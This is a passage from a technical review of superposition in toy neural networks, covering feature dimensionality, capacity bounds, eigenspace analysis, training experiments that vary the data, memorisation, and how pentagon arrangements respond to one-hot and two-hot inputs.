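Elhage and colleagues also noticed that several of the shapes solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The connection comes from inputs with a single active feature. Suppose that all features are equally important, all biases are zero, and the network stores a fixed number of features with length 1 and drops the rest. Each stored feature then comes back correctly when it is on alone, so the only errors that depend on the arrangement are false readings of other stored features. Their total is proportional to

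Σ_{i≠j} max(0, W_i·W_j)²

Minimising this sum is equivalent to arranging points on a sphere in m dimensions, where the points repel each other only when they are less than 90 degrees apart, unlike electrons, which repel at any distance. The sum is therefore zero for opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, so it can't explain why a network would learn one of these arrangements rather than another. That must depend on something the simplified problem leaves out, such as inputs with several active features.

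A shape also shows which inputs the network can't tell apart. Flattening three-dimensional space along the direction (1, 1, 1) turns three perpendicular feature directions into the triangle of the colour example. The lost direction is the input in which all three features are equally active. This is a good direction to lose when the features are equally important and sparse, because all three are rarely active together.

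Feature dimensionality can also show how a network changes during training. Elhage and colleagues followed one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. The D_i of some features jumped from one value to another, and the loss dropped suddenly each time. They suspect that smooth-looking loss curves in larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. Tom McGrath's exact solution for two features in one dimension shows that, for some settings, the loss has two separate minima. A network moving from one minimum to the other could explain the jumps.

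Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the plot of feature dimensionality and the jumps. In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two members of the original team, reported that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for space, especially at high sparsity, and when training lasted longer. Blurred clusters may therefore sometimes result from unfinished training.

### Capacity is the same quantity

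In the same year, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, described superposition as the division of a limited budget. They defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula for D_i by |W_i|² gives this expression, so capacity and feature dimensionality are identical. When a feature's weight vector has length zero, the formula is undefined, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

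Elhage and colleagues had observed that the dimensionalities add up to m when features are packed efficiently, and Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum can never be larger than m. The proof starts with row i of the overlap matrix W^T W, which contains the inner products of W_i with all n feature directions. Dividing this row by its length gives a unit vector u_i whose i-th entry, squared, is D_i. Every row of W^T W is a linear combination of the m rows of W, so the u_i all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions.

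Now imagine the shadow that the i-th coordinate axis casts on this subspace, that is, the perpendicular projection of a unit vector along that axis. No unit vector in the subspace can have an i-th entry larger than the length of this shadow. If ℓ_i is the squared length of the shadow, then D_i ≤ ℓ_i. To add up the ℓ_i, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Each ℓ_i is the sum of the squares of their i-th entries, so adding over all i gives the squared length of each spanning vector, which is 1, once for every dimension. Therefore

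Σ_i D_i ≤ Σ_i ℓ_i ≤ m

If features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, both quantities measure how well a linear decoder recovers a feature. D_i is the squared correlation between x_i and the raw readout W_i·h, which is the R² of a decoder that reads along the feature's own direction and rescales the result optimally. The larger quantity, ℓ_i, is the R² of the best linear decoder, which may read along any direction. Scherlis and colleagues proposed ℓ_i as an alternative definition of capacity and suspected this connection but did not check it. It follows from the standard formula for linear regression.

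For the pentagon, both quantities equal 0.4. For two features in a plane at 60 degrees to each other, D_i is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, while ℓ_i is 1 because separate readout directions recover both features perfectly. The capacities D_i add up to 1.6, although the plane has two dimensions. A total below m therefore means that a linear decoder could do better by reading along directions other than the features' own, not that the network has left dimensions unused.

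### A quadratic network with different shapes

Scherlis and colleagues applied the idea to a network that has to compute something rather than reproduce its input. The target is a single number, y = Σ_i a_i x_i², where the coefficient a_i sets how much feature i matters. The network squares the activation of each hidden neuron and adds up the results and a bias, so its output is |Wx|² + b. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, and the best bias, the expected squared error is

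L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum measures errors in the features' own contributions, and the second measures products of different features that appear in the output but not in the target. The second sum equals Σ_i |W_i|⁴(1/D_i − 1) by the definition of D_i, so the loss depends only on the lengths of the directions and on their capacities.

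The best division of the budget can then be calculated. When κ is at most 3, sharing dimensions brings no benefit, so the m features with the largest coefficients each get their own dimension and the network ignores the rest. When κ is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If a feature is on with probability p, and its value when on is uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, then κ is 1.8/p, which equals 3 when p = 0.6.

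The total capacity is exactly m at the optimum. Scherlis and colleagues proved that in every weight matrix with this property, the stored features fall into blocks at right angles to each other, and the directions within a block spread evenly over the block's dimensions. The ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues have many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block.

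Storing six equally important features in three dimensions illustrates the difference. The features can form three opposite pairs, or they can lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. In the icosahedron arrangement, which is an equiangular tight frame, any two directions overlap by about 0.45 in absolute value. Every feature has D_i = 1/2 in both arrangements, because its squared overlaps with the other features sum to 1² = 1 in the pairs and 5 × 0.45², also about 1, in the icosahedron. The quadratic network has the same loss for both, so training does not favor the pairs. Training the ReLU network can favor them because, with one feature on and no bias, the pairs cause no errors, while the icosahedron directions always have some positive overlaps, which do cause errors, whichever way they point along their lines. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that trained weights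 sometimes resemble equiangular tight frames, so a ReLU network can also reach arrangements other than opposite pairs.

Scherlis and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the lengths of the directions. In a single block, the squared length of each direction is proportional to its capacity. The best solution for the quadratic network has this proportion anyway, so using one block does not make its solution worse. With many small blocks, the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can lengthen or shorten the directions in one block without affecting the others. They suggest that the ReLU network benefits from this freedom.

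The two networks also differed when Scherlis and colleagues varied sparsity and the importance of one feature. In Elhage and colleagues' network, that feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of settings, as expected for opposite pairs. In the computing network, it changed more gradually between 0 and 1. That network showed a similar general pattern with a quadratic function, a ReLU or a GELU (a smoothed ReLU), so the activation function alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

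Block size affects how easy a network is to interpret. If all features are in opposite pairs, rotating the hidden space can give each pair its own neuron, which then responds to only two features. In a large block, no rotation can separate the features this way, so neurons respond to many of them.

### Eigenspaces and tight frames

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same shapes using the m-by-m matrix F = WW^T, called the frame operator. Renumbering the features rearranges the overlap matrix W^T W but leaves F unchanged. For a unit vector u in the hidden space, u·Fu equals Σ_j (u·W_j)², which measures how heavily the features use that direction.

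An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. All directions with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace, and different eigenspaces are at right angles. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on a perpendicular line. The eigenvalue is 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the line. Each weight vector has length 1, so dividing its squared length by the eigenvalue gives D_i = 2/3 for "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and 1/2 for "heads" and "tails".

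A direction can also be spread over several eigenspaces. In that case

D_i = |W_i|² / (average of λ), ℓ_i = |W_i|² × (average of 1/λ)

where λ stands for the eigenvalues, and each average weights them by the share of W_i's squared length in the corresponding eigenspace. The average of λ times the average of 1/λ is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the weight falls on a single eigenvalue. This again gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i, and it also shows when the two are equal.

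The main theorem applies when W has rank m and the dimensionalities add up to exactly m. Since the ℓ_i also add up to m, D_i must equal ℓ_i for every feature, and each stored feature must lie in a single eigenspace. A second theorem shows that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, meaning that they spread evenly over it. The two features at 60 degrees don't satisfy the assumption. Their frame operator has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, and each direction has three quarters of its squared length in the first eigenspace and a quarter in the second. The weighted average of λ is therefore 1.25, which gives the D_i of 0.8 calculated above.

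For exact saturation, this is close to the block structure that Scherlis and colleagues already proved. Ivanov and colleagues also analyse approximate saturation, which is all that real training runs reach. They trained 3,200 standard ReLU networks with n = 1,024 features, using 32 values of m between 16 and 512, 50 levels of sparsity between 0 and 0.99, and two random starting points for each combination. The sum of the dimensionalities was close to m throughout, but slightly lower at high sparsity, where some features spread over several eigenspaces.

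Another theorem limits such features' share of the sum of the ℓ_i. If the sum of the D_i is a fraction ε below m, the features whose D_i is at least a fraction τ below ℓ_i account for at most ε/τ of the sum of the ℓ_i. For example, if the sum of the D_i is 1% below m, features with a shortfall of 20% or more account for at most 5%. There could still be many of them if each has a small ℓ_i.

Finding the eigenspaces isn't always enough to identify the shapes. If a network's features form 30 opposite pairs of unit length, every direction in the hidden space has eigenvalue 2. A single eigenspace then covers all 30 dimensions, and the theorem doesn't show that the features come in pairs. The icosahedron example has the same problem, since both arrangements have F equal to twice the identity matrix. A cube and a square antiprism both put eight features in three dimensions, so they share a D_i of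 3/8, but Elhage and colleagues found only the antiprism. To tell such cases apart, Ivanov and colleagues go back to the overlap matrix for each group of features and compare the pattern of its eigenspaces with those of known symmetrical arrangements.

The theorems describe weight matrices that satisfy the assumption, but they don't prove that training will produce such a matrix. Ivanov and colleagues do show that tight frames can be resting points of training when all features are equally sparse, and they hypothesise that these points are stable. They have confirmed saturation only in toy models, and they attribute the clean results partly to the structure of the standard network, in which training depends on the weights only through the overlap matrix.

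### Identical measurements, different recovery

Reversing a feature direction, so that W_i becomes −W_i, changes none of the summary measurements in this section, including its length, the squared projections, the dimensionalities and F. But it can determine whether the network can recover a feature. When two independent features are sparse, a ReLU decoder can recover both accurately from opposite directions, but no decoder can do so from identical ones. The dimensionality is 1/2 in both cases, and McGrath's exact solutions include both arrangements.

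The overlap matrix retains the sign, but even the full matrix doesn't determine how accurately the features are recovered. For the opposite pair, the ReLU decoder's R² falls from 0.95 to 0.57 if each feature is on 30% of the time instead of 5%, with the same weights. A linear decoder achieves 0.5 in both cases. Accuracy therefore depends on the decoder and the input distribution, which W doesn't specify.

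The feature directions also don't show whether the network uses a feature. If the bias for one member of the opposite pair were −10, the network would output zero for that feature on every input, but its D_i would still be 1/2. The measurements can also mislead when input and output weights differ. In a network trained to compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that take in one feature with a large weight and another with a small one, for example 2 and −1/2, and compensate with output weights of 1/2 and 2. The dimensionalities calculated from that neuron's input weights alone would be 0.94 and 0.06, although the output weights restore both features to full strength.

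Elhage and colleagues doubted that the shapes themselves would appear in larger networks. They said the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. The cleanest shapes came from features with equal importance and sparsity, and features in real networks almost certainly differ in both. The single large block in the quadratic network also shows that the shapes depend on the task, even when the features are equally sparse and independent. Shi and colleagues add that in language models some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions. Such a quantity has no single vector W_i whose length or dimensionality a researcher could measure.

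## Training experiments that vary the data

The weights of a trained network show which features it stores, but not why it stores those and drops others. To find out why, researchers change the data, train the same kind of network again and compare the results. They also calculate which weights would give the lowest loss. The trained weights can differ from these, because training changes the weights in small steps and can stop where no small step lowers the loss, even if a better solution exists.

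### Two features competing for one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained the standard ReLU network with two features and a single hidden dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1 and varied the importance I of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and the probability p that each feature is on from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results as what physicists call a phase diagram, showing whether the networks ignored feature 2, stored it in the same dimension as feature 1, or stored it alone.

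They compared this map with a calculation that considers only three settings of the weights. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the expected losses are:

| Weights [W_1, W_2] | What happens to feature 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | Ignored | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [0, 1] | Dedicated dimension | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [1, −1] | Shared dimension | (1 + I)p²/6 |

In the first two rows, the bias supplies the mean of the dropped feature, so the loss is that feature's variance times its importance. In the third row, the biases are zero, and errors occur only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values, and the average square of the smaller value is 1/6.

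When the two features are equally important, sharing the dimension has the lowest loss of the three options if p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. When one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing has the lowest loss only if p is below 0.16. Above that, the best option is to give the whole dimension to the more important feature and ignore the other.

The trained networks showed the same three regions with sharp boundaries. Elhage and colleagues describe the change as first-order because two loss curves cross and the best solution switches abruptly. But the calculation allows only three fixed settings, so its best solution can only change abruptly. Tom McGrath's exact solution is a better test because it lets both weights take any value, although it leaves out the biases. In one of his examples, the best weights changed smoothly with sparsity. He thinks this explains a blurry patch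 in the phase diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

His solution also includes the merged features described earlier, where both weights are close to 1/√2 and the network outputs (x_1 + x_2)/2 for each feature. With equal importance and no biases, merging gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 for ignoring one feature and p²/3 for opposite directions. Merging therefore has a lower loss than ignoring one feature at every p, and a lower loss than opposite directions when p is above 4/7. A bias removes the advantage over ignoring one feature, because the network can then output the dropped feature's mean, which also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4.

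The switch between merged and opposite directions appears to be abrupt. McGrath noted that near such a switch, training can reach the best solution from far fewer starting points than a worse one. A trained network may therefore end up with the solution from the wrong side of the boundary, and averaging over several networks doesn't fix this if most of them do the same. The diagrams of these boundaries also looked quite different when Redwood Research reproduced them with other activation functions.

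Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. The candidate solutions were dropping the third feature, dropping one of the others, putting the third in an opposite pair with one of the others, and pairing the other two while giving the third its own dimension. They again found sharp boundaries. They didn't include the triangle, in which all three features share the two dimensions. For equally important features with unit-length directions and no biases, the triangle's loss is about 0.375p² at high sparsity, slightly higher than the 0.333p² for pairing two features and giving the third its own dimension. Adjusting the lengths and biases could change that order.

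Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in networks that represented five features in two dimensions. At p = 0.05 for every feature, the best trained network arranged the features in a regular pentagon. When one feature was made more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it was made rarer, they moved closer, and below some frequency the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training in two dimensions often ended in poor solutions, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They used the rejected runs to trace the losses of the pentagon and the paired arrangement on both sides of the change, and the two curves crossed.

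### From partial to full representation

In networks with thousands of features, it makes more sense to ask how many features are stored than which shape each one belongs to. *Emergent phases of superposition*, whose experiments with 10,000 features revealed a critical width, counts the stored features with

r = (Σ_i |W_i|²)² / Σ_i |W_i|⁴

which equals the number of stored features if they all have the same length and the rest have length zero.

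Below the critical width, the networks split the features into a stored group and a dropped group, although nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another. The reason is that the benefit of storing features grows in proportion to r, while the total interference grows as r², because each new feature also disturbs those already stored. In the paper's approximation, the loss per feature is

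L(r) ≈ (r/n)² · (2σ²k²/(mn)) log(n/k) + (1 − r/n) · (k/n)(v² + σ²)

where v and σ² are the mean and variance of an active feature's value. The best r rises in proportion to m until it reaches n. For the values in the experiment, which were uniform between 0 and 2, the constant factor in the critical width is 1, so that happens at a width of about 265. At half this width, a stored feature in a full network already has no more error than a dropped one. The network still does better to drop some features, because each one it stores adds to the errors of the others.

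In training, the two groups had merged into one by a width of 350. The number of stored features rose continuously up to that point and exceeded m at every width, so even the narrow networks were using superposition. If features are rare enough, a network without overlaps is never optimal, because adding a feature opposite to one of m features at right angles removes an error of order p and adds one of order p².

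That argument applies to true optima, but the formula for L(r) gives only an approximate optimum. It assumes two uniform groups and interference that follows a bell curve. The trained networks did slightly better than predicted in the full phase, because their interference had fewer of the large positive values that get past the ReLU. They did negligibly worse on dropped features, where the best bias is the feature's mean but training usually left the bias negative. The output for such a feature was then always zero, so small changes in the bias did not affect the loss and training could not correct it.

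The training results were consistent, though a better solution could still exist. The networks saw fresh random data at each of 30,000 steps, and extending training to as many as 50,000 steps changed nothing. Ten random starting points gave almost identical losses and counts in the settings where the researchers tried them.

Uneven feature frequencies change which features a network stores. When feature i is on with probability proportional to i^(−α), the most frequent features get direction vectors first and the rarest last. Vector length clearly separates stored features from dropped ones for α up to about 1, but at α = 2 the lengths vary continuously and there is no clear line between the two groups. Among stored features, the more frequent ones have slightly shorter vectors. They occupy a larger share of the hidden space and have less interference, so they need biases that are less negative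 and less extra length to compensate. Length therefore doesn't rank stored features by how well the network handles them.

### Features that occur together

In the experiments described so far, each feature was on or off independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. The features in a correlated set are either all on or all off, though their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is on at a time.

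The trained networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room. With less room, they placed the features next to each other, so that interference was positive rather than negative. With even less room, they merged the features. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

A single correlated pair in one dimension shows why. If two features always come on together, storing them in opposite directions makes their signals partly cancel, and the expected squared error is 1/3 whenever the pair is on. Giving both a weight of 1/√2 reduces it to 1/12. The network then stores (x_1 + x_2)/√2, which is the pair's first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. It loses the difference, (x_1 − x_2)/√2. When the pair is on, the sum accounts for seven eighths of the average squared size of the input, so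 losing the difference causes less error than losing the sum.

One experiment trained networks with two hidden dimensions on six features that formed three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged them in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved closer together and merged. On very dense data, the network found the same solution as principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data.

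Another experiment used two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. The six directions often ended up as the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Features from the same set were therefore at right angles, and only features from different sets interfered. Training reached this arrangement by several routes, and Elhage and colleagues call it a strong attractor, though this does not prove that it is optimal. Similarly, a larger network with two correlated sets used superposition overall, but the features within each set were nearly perpendicular. If real networks do the same, methods that assume perpendicular features might work on a narrow range of inputs where only one set is active. Elhage and colleagues warn that this would not be enough for safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs.

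### Word features from real text

Correlations in real data are more complicated than a few identical sets. Prieto and colleagues built their 10,000 word features from Wikipedia text, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. They treated each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs as one passage, which gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of zeros and ones. They trained the standard ReLU network to compress and rebuild these lists.

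The simplest example of helpful interference is two features that are always equal, stored in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. Each feature's own signal gives half its value, and the interference from the other supplies the missing half. More generally, suppose the data vary in no more than m independent directions. The best linear network projects the input onto those directions and rebuilds it exactly, so the interference on feature i is

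Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j = (1 − |W_i|²) x_i

which is exactly the part of the signal that is missing. Real text satisfies this condition only approximately, and the remainder causes errors that a ReLU can partly remove.

Prieto and colleagues first tested a small artificial case with 12 features arranged like the months of the year, so that neighbouring features tend to be on together. A linear network always learned the projection, its known optimum. The ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it placed them all at right angles to each other. These results come from training networks, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when a network learns each arrangement.

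The researchers explain one influence, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. If each feature is stored at full length, the squared lengths add up to about the number of features, while for a projection onto m dimensions they add up to m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200, so the penalty favours the projection. In the text experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

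In a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. The same circle appears in the word counts, because January occurs more often near December and February than near August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and none of their directions were at right angles to each other, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

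Individual words show the two strategies working together. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary text, but the network hardly reconstructed them when they were the only words in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. As a result, the network reconstructed words poorly in unusual surroundings. For example, "Christmas" alone produced an output of 0.2 instead of 1.

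Prieto and colleagues counted how many words a network with 800 dimensions represented with each strategy. At a threshold of R² = 0.5, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. More than half of the vocabulary falls in neither group. These counts would change under the definition of superposition used earlier, because its tolerance of 0.1 is much stricter than this threshold.

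A word can have a meaningful position even if the network reconstructs it poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters. In a network with 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy and chemistry had their own groups, although many were poorly reconstructed. The network had encoded what these words share with their neighbours, but not enough to recover whether a particular word was present.

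This helps reconcile the text results with the merged pairs of Elhage and colleagues. In those pairs, the two values varied independently when the pair was active, so projecting them onto their sum lost much of the data and made the two features indistinguishable. In the text data, a few co-occurrence patterns account for much of the variation, so a projection can keep related words close together without merging them.

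### A circle that correlations don't explain

Circles can also appear when the inputs have no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network first converted each number into a learned list of 100 values, called its embedding. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the training and test data combined, so no two numbers appeared together more often than chance. Yet the embeddings formed circles in certain planes.

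The network is better described as storing two quantities that vary from number to number, the cosine and sine of an angle, than as crowding 113 separate features, each with its own direction, into a plane. These quantities are useful for the task because the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles can be computed from those of the separate angles. Each quantity needs one direction, and the numbers form a circle because the cosine and sine of an angle always give a point on one. Prieto and colleagues call such quantities value-coding features, and use the term presence-coding for features that record whether something is there.

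They tested this by removing parts of the embeddings. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 3%. In a second network, which learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, keeping only the two directions for map coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%. In both networks, the directions that preserved most of the accuracy made up less than a tenth of the dimensions.

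Similar circles can therefore have different explanations. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern of co-occurrence in the data matches the circle, as it does for the months in text but not for the numbers. This check is harder to apply to a large language model, where correlated inputs and useful calculations may both contribute to the same shape.

### Storing examples instead of features

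The networks described above that learned to reconstruct their inputs all had plenty of data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) limited the training set to T examples. They used two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. They also rescaled every input to length one.

With few training examples, the feature directions appeared scattered with no clear shape, but the hidden activity for the T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had treated each example as if it were a feature. This works because an example typically has only about ten active features out of 10,000, so two examples rarely have any in common. The network also never receives two examples at once, so they can share dimensions without the collisions that limit ordinary features. If the examples are exactly perpendicular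 and the computer has unlimited precision, a network with two hidden dimensions can memorise any number of them perfectly. In that ideal case, the polygon is optimal for the training data, although it is useless for new inputs.

With many examples, the network instead stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the average loss on new data rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent. The loss peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than the 1 that a network would get by always outputting zero.

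The exact boundaries are uncertain. Henighan and colleagues saw the pentagon with about 5,000 or more examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, saw it only with 20,000 or more, and his losses in the middle range reached 5,000. They could not explain the difference. Two-dimensional networks are hard to train, and Henighan and colleagues used 50,000 updates on the full training set, sometimes keeping the best of several runs.

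Jermyn also tested what determines when networks switch from memorising examples to storing features. Changing the weight decay did not affect when the switch happened, but changing the sparsity did. Networks began to store features once each feature appeared about ten times in the training set, though this pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. In another test, he gave a network 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, but included one of them five times. The network stored four features and, in place of a fifth, the repeated example. A large dataset with some duplicates can therefore produce a mixture of features and memorised examples.

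### Mixed neurons when there is room for every feature

A neuron can respond to two unrelated features because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can also happen by accident in a network with more neurons than features. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), explains the mechanism.

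The network resembles the standard one but has no biases, at least as many hidden neurons as features, and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. The penalty makes individual neurons matter, since without it the researchers could rotate the hidden space freely. The training data consist only of inputs with one active feature. For feature i, the pressure to grow on its weight to a given neuron is proportional to that weight, while the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength λ. Ignoring constants and interference, a weight grows only if its size is above

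λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

As the length of the vector W_i approaches one, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it. Eventually only the largest weight remains, so a single neuron represents the feature.

The neuron that ends up representing a feature depends mainly on the random starting weights. With m neurons, two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and n features form about n²/2 pairs. If the two weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and at most one of them stays there. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is two or three, even though giving each feature its own neuron would leave 900 unused. The experiments agreed with this estimate.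 Avoiding this sharing by adding neurons would take roughly n² neurons.

On these data, the opposite pair that shares a neuron has the same reconstruction error and the same penalty as a pair with separate neurons, so the starting weights determine which arrangement training produces. But this result depends on the features never being on together. If they sometimes were, the shared neuron would cause errors that separate neurons would avoid. A reader of the report predicted that shared neurons would then become much rarer or disappear. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but expected accidental sharing to persist when features coincide only rarely, as most unrelated features do. The 2024 paper adds that noise in the neurons, not only the activation penalty, can produce the effect.

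Such a pair satisfies the definition of superposition adopted here, because the two directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers both features. But a lack of dimensions did not cause the overlap, so counting mixed neurons can't measure how short of dimensions a network is. As a possible remedy, the 2023 report suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This would not work for a network that is truly full.

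## Switching on one feature at a time: one-hot inputs

A one-hot input has one active feature and all others at zero. Lecomte and colleagues trained their networks only on one-hot inputs, so errors that occur only when two features are active could not influence the result. Researchers also use one-hot inputs to test finished networks, and these tests miss the same errors.

### The response table

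In the standard network, a one-hot input with feature i set to x produces the hidden activity xW_i, and output j is ReLU(x W_j·W_i + b_j). Repeating this for every feature gives a table with one row per input feature and one column per output. The diagonal entries are signal and the rest are leakage, so a perfect network has x along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A zero on the diagonal means that the network outputs zero for a feature when that feature is switched on at that value, even if its weight vector is long. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, trained standard networks with six features and two hidden dimensions only on one-hot inputs. Some runs stayed for long stretches in arrangements where a feature's bias was so negative that its output was zero on every input.

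A dropped feature can also appear as a column of identical positive numbers, because the bias supplies the feature's average, which is 1/12 in Chen and colleagues' data. Testing the all-zero input as well shows how much of each column is a constant rather than leakage, because the network then outputs ReLU(b).

A diagonal entry between zero and x means the network has shrunk the signal. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that a network that has to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons returns about 0.81 of each positive value. Positive entries off the diagonal are false positives, apart from the constant that the bias adds.

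A looser test requires only that the largest output in each row be the right one, which is easy to pass. Suppose 100 feature directions of length one are spread evenly around a circle, with no biases. Switching on one feature at value 1 gives 1 for that feature, 0.998 for each of its two neighbours and a positive output for 46 others. The right output is still the largest every time. The result is fragile, because making a neighbour's vector just over 0.2% longer would make its output the largest.

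### The pentagon, one feature at a time

One example is five features, numbered in order around a pentagon in two dimensions. If their vectors have unit length, the overlap is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between non-neighbours.

With longer vectors and a negative bias b, the network can reproduce a value of 1 exactly if |W_i|² + b = 1. (The formula that Elhage and colleagues give, |W_i| = 1/(1 − b_i), does not satisfy this.) To bring the neighbours to exactly zero, it needs 0.309|W_i|² + b = 0. Both conditions hold when the squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447.

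With feature 1 on at value 1, the five totals before the ReLU are then:

- feature 1: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- features 2 and 5: 0.447 − 0.447 = 0
- features 3 and 4: −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618

The ReLU turns the last two into zeros, so the output is exactly right. By symmetry, the output is also exactly right for every other feature. The response table is therefore the same as for a network with five dimensions and no overlap.

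At other values the outputs are wrong, because the bias subtracts a fixed amount while the extra length adds an amount proportional to the input. An input of 0.5 gives 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447, or about 0.28, and any input below 0.309 gives zero.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, another pentagon does better than the one that reproduces 1 exactly. Chen and colleagues calculated that the pentagon's loss on one-hot inputs is stationary at a length of 1.170 (1.370 when squared) and a bias of −0.282. The two networks respond as follows.

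| Feature 1 on at | Exact at 1: feature 1 | Exact at 1: each neighbour | Chen and colleagues: feature 1 | Chen and colleagues: each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.14 |

The second network looks worse when tested only at value 1, with an inflated signal and two false positives in every row. But its total squared error averaged over all values from 0 to 1 is 0.016, compared with 0.032 for the network with the perfect table.

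Three features at 120 degrees to each other don't have this problem, because all their overlaps are negative and the network needs no bias.

### The pentagon with two features on

The pentagon that is exact at 1 fails in two different ways when two features are on together at value 1.

| Features on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
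| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so each adds 0.447 to the other's total. The bias is applied only once to each total, but it would have to offset both this addition and the extra length of the feature's own vector, so both outputs are too large.

Features 1 and 3 are not neighbours, and each subtracts 1.171 from the other. The total for feature 1 is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.447 from each, which leaves 0.447 after the bias. The network therefore outputs zero for both active features and a positive value for one that is off. The total squared error is 2.2, more than the 2 it would get by outputting all zeros. Half of the ten possible pairs are non-neighbours like this one. In the pentagon of Chen and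 colleagues, features 1 and 3 also come out at zero, and feature 2 comes out at 0.56.

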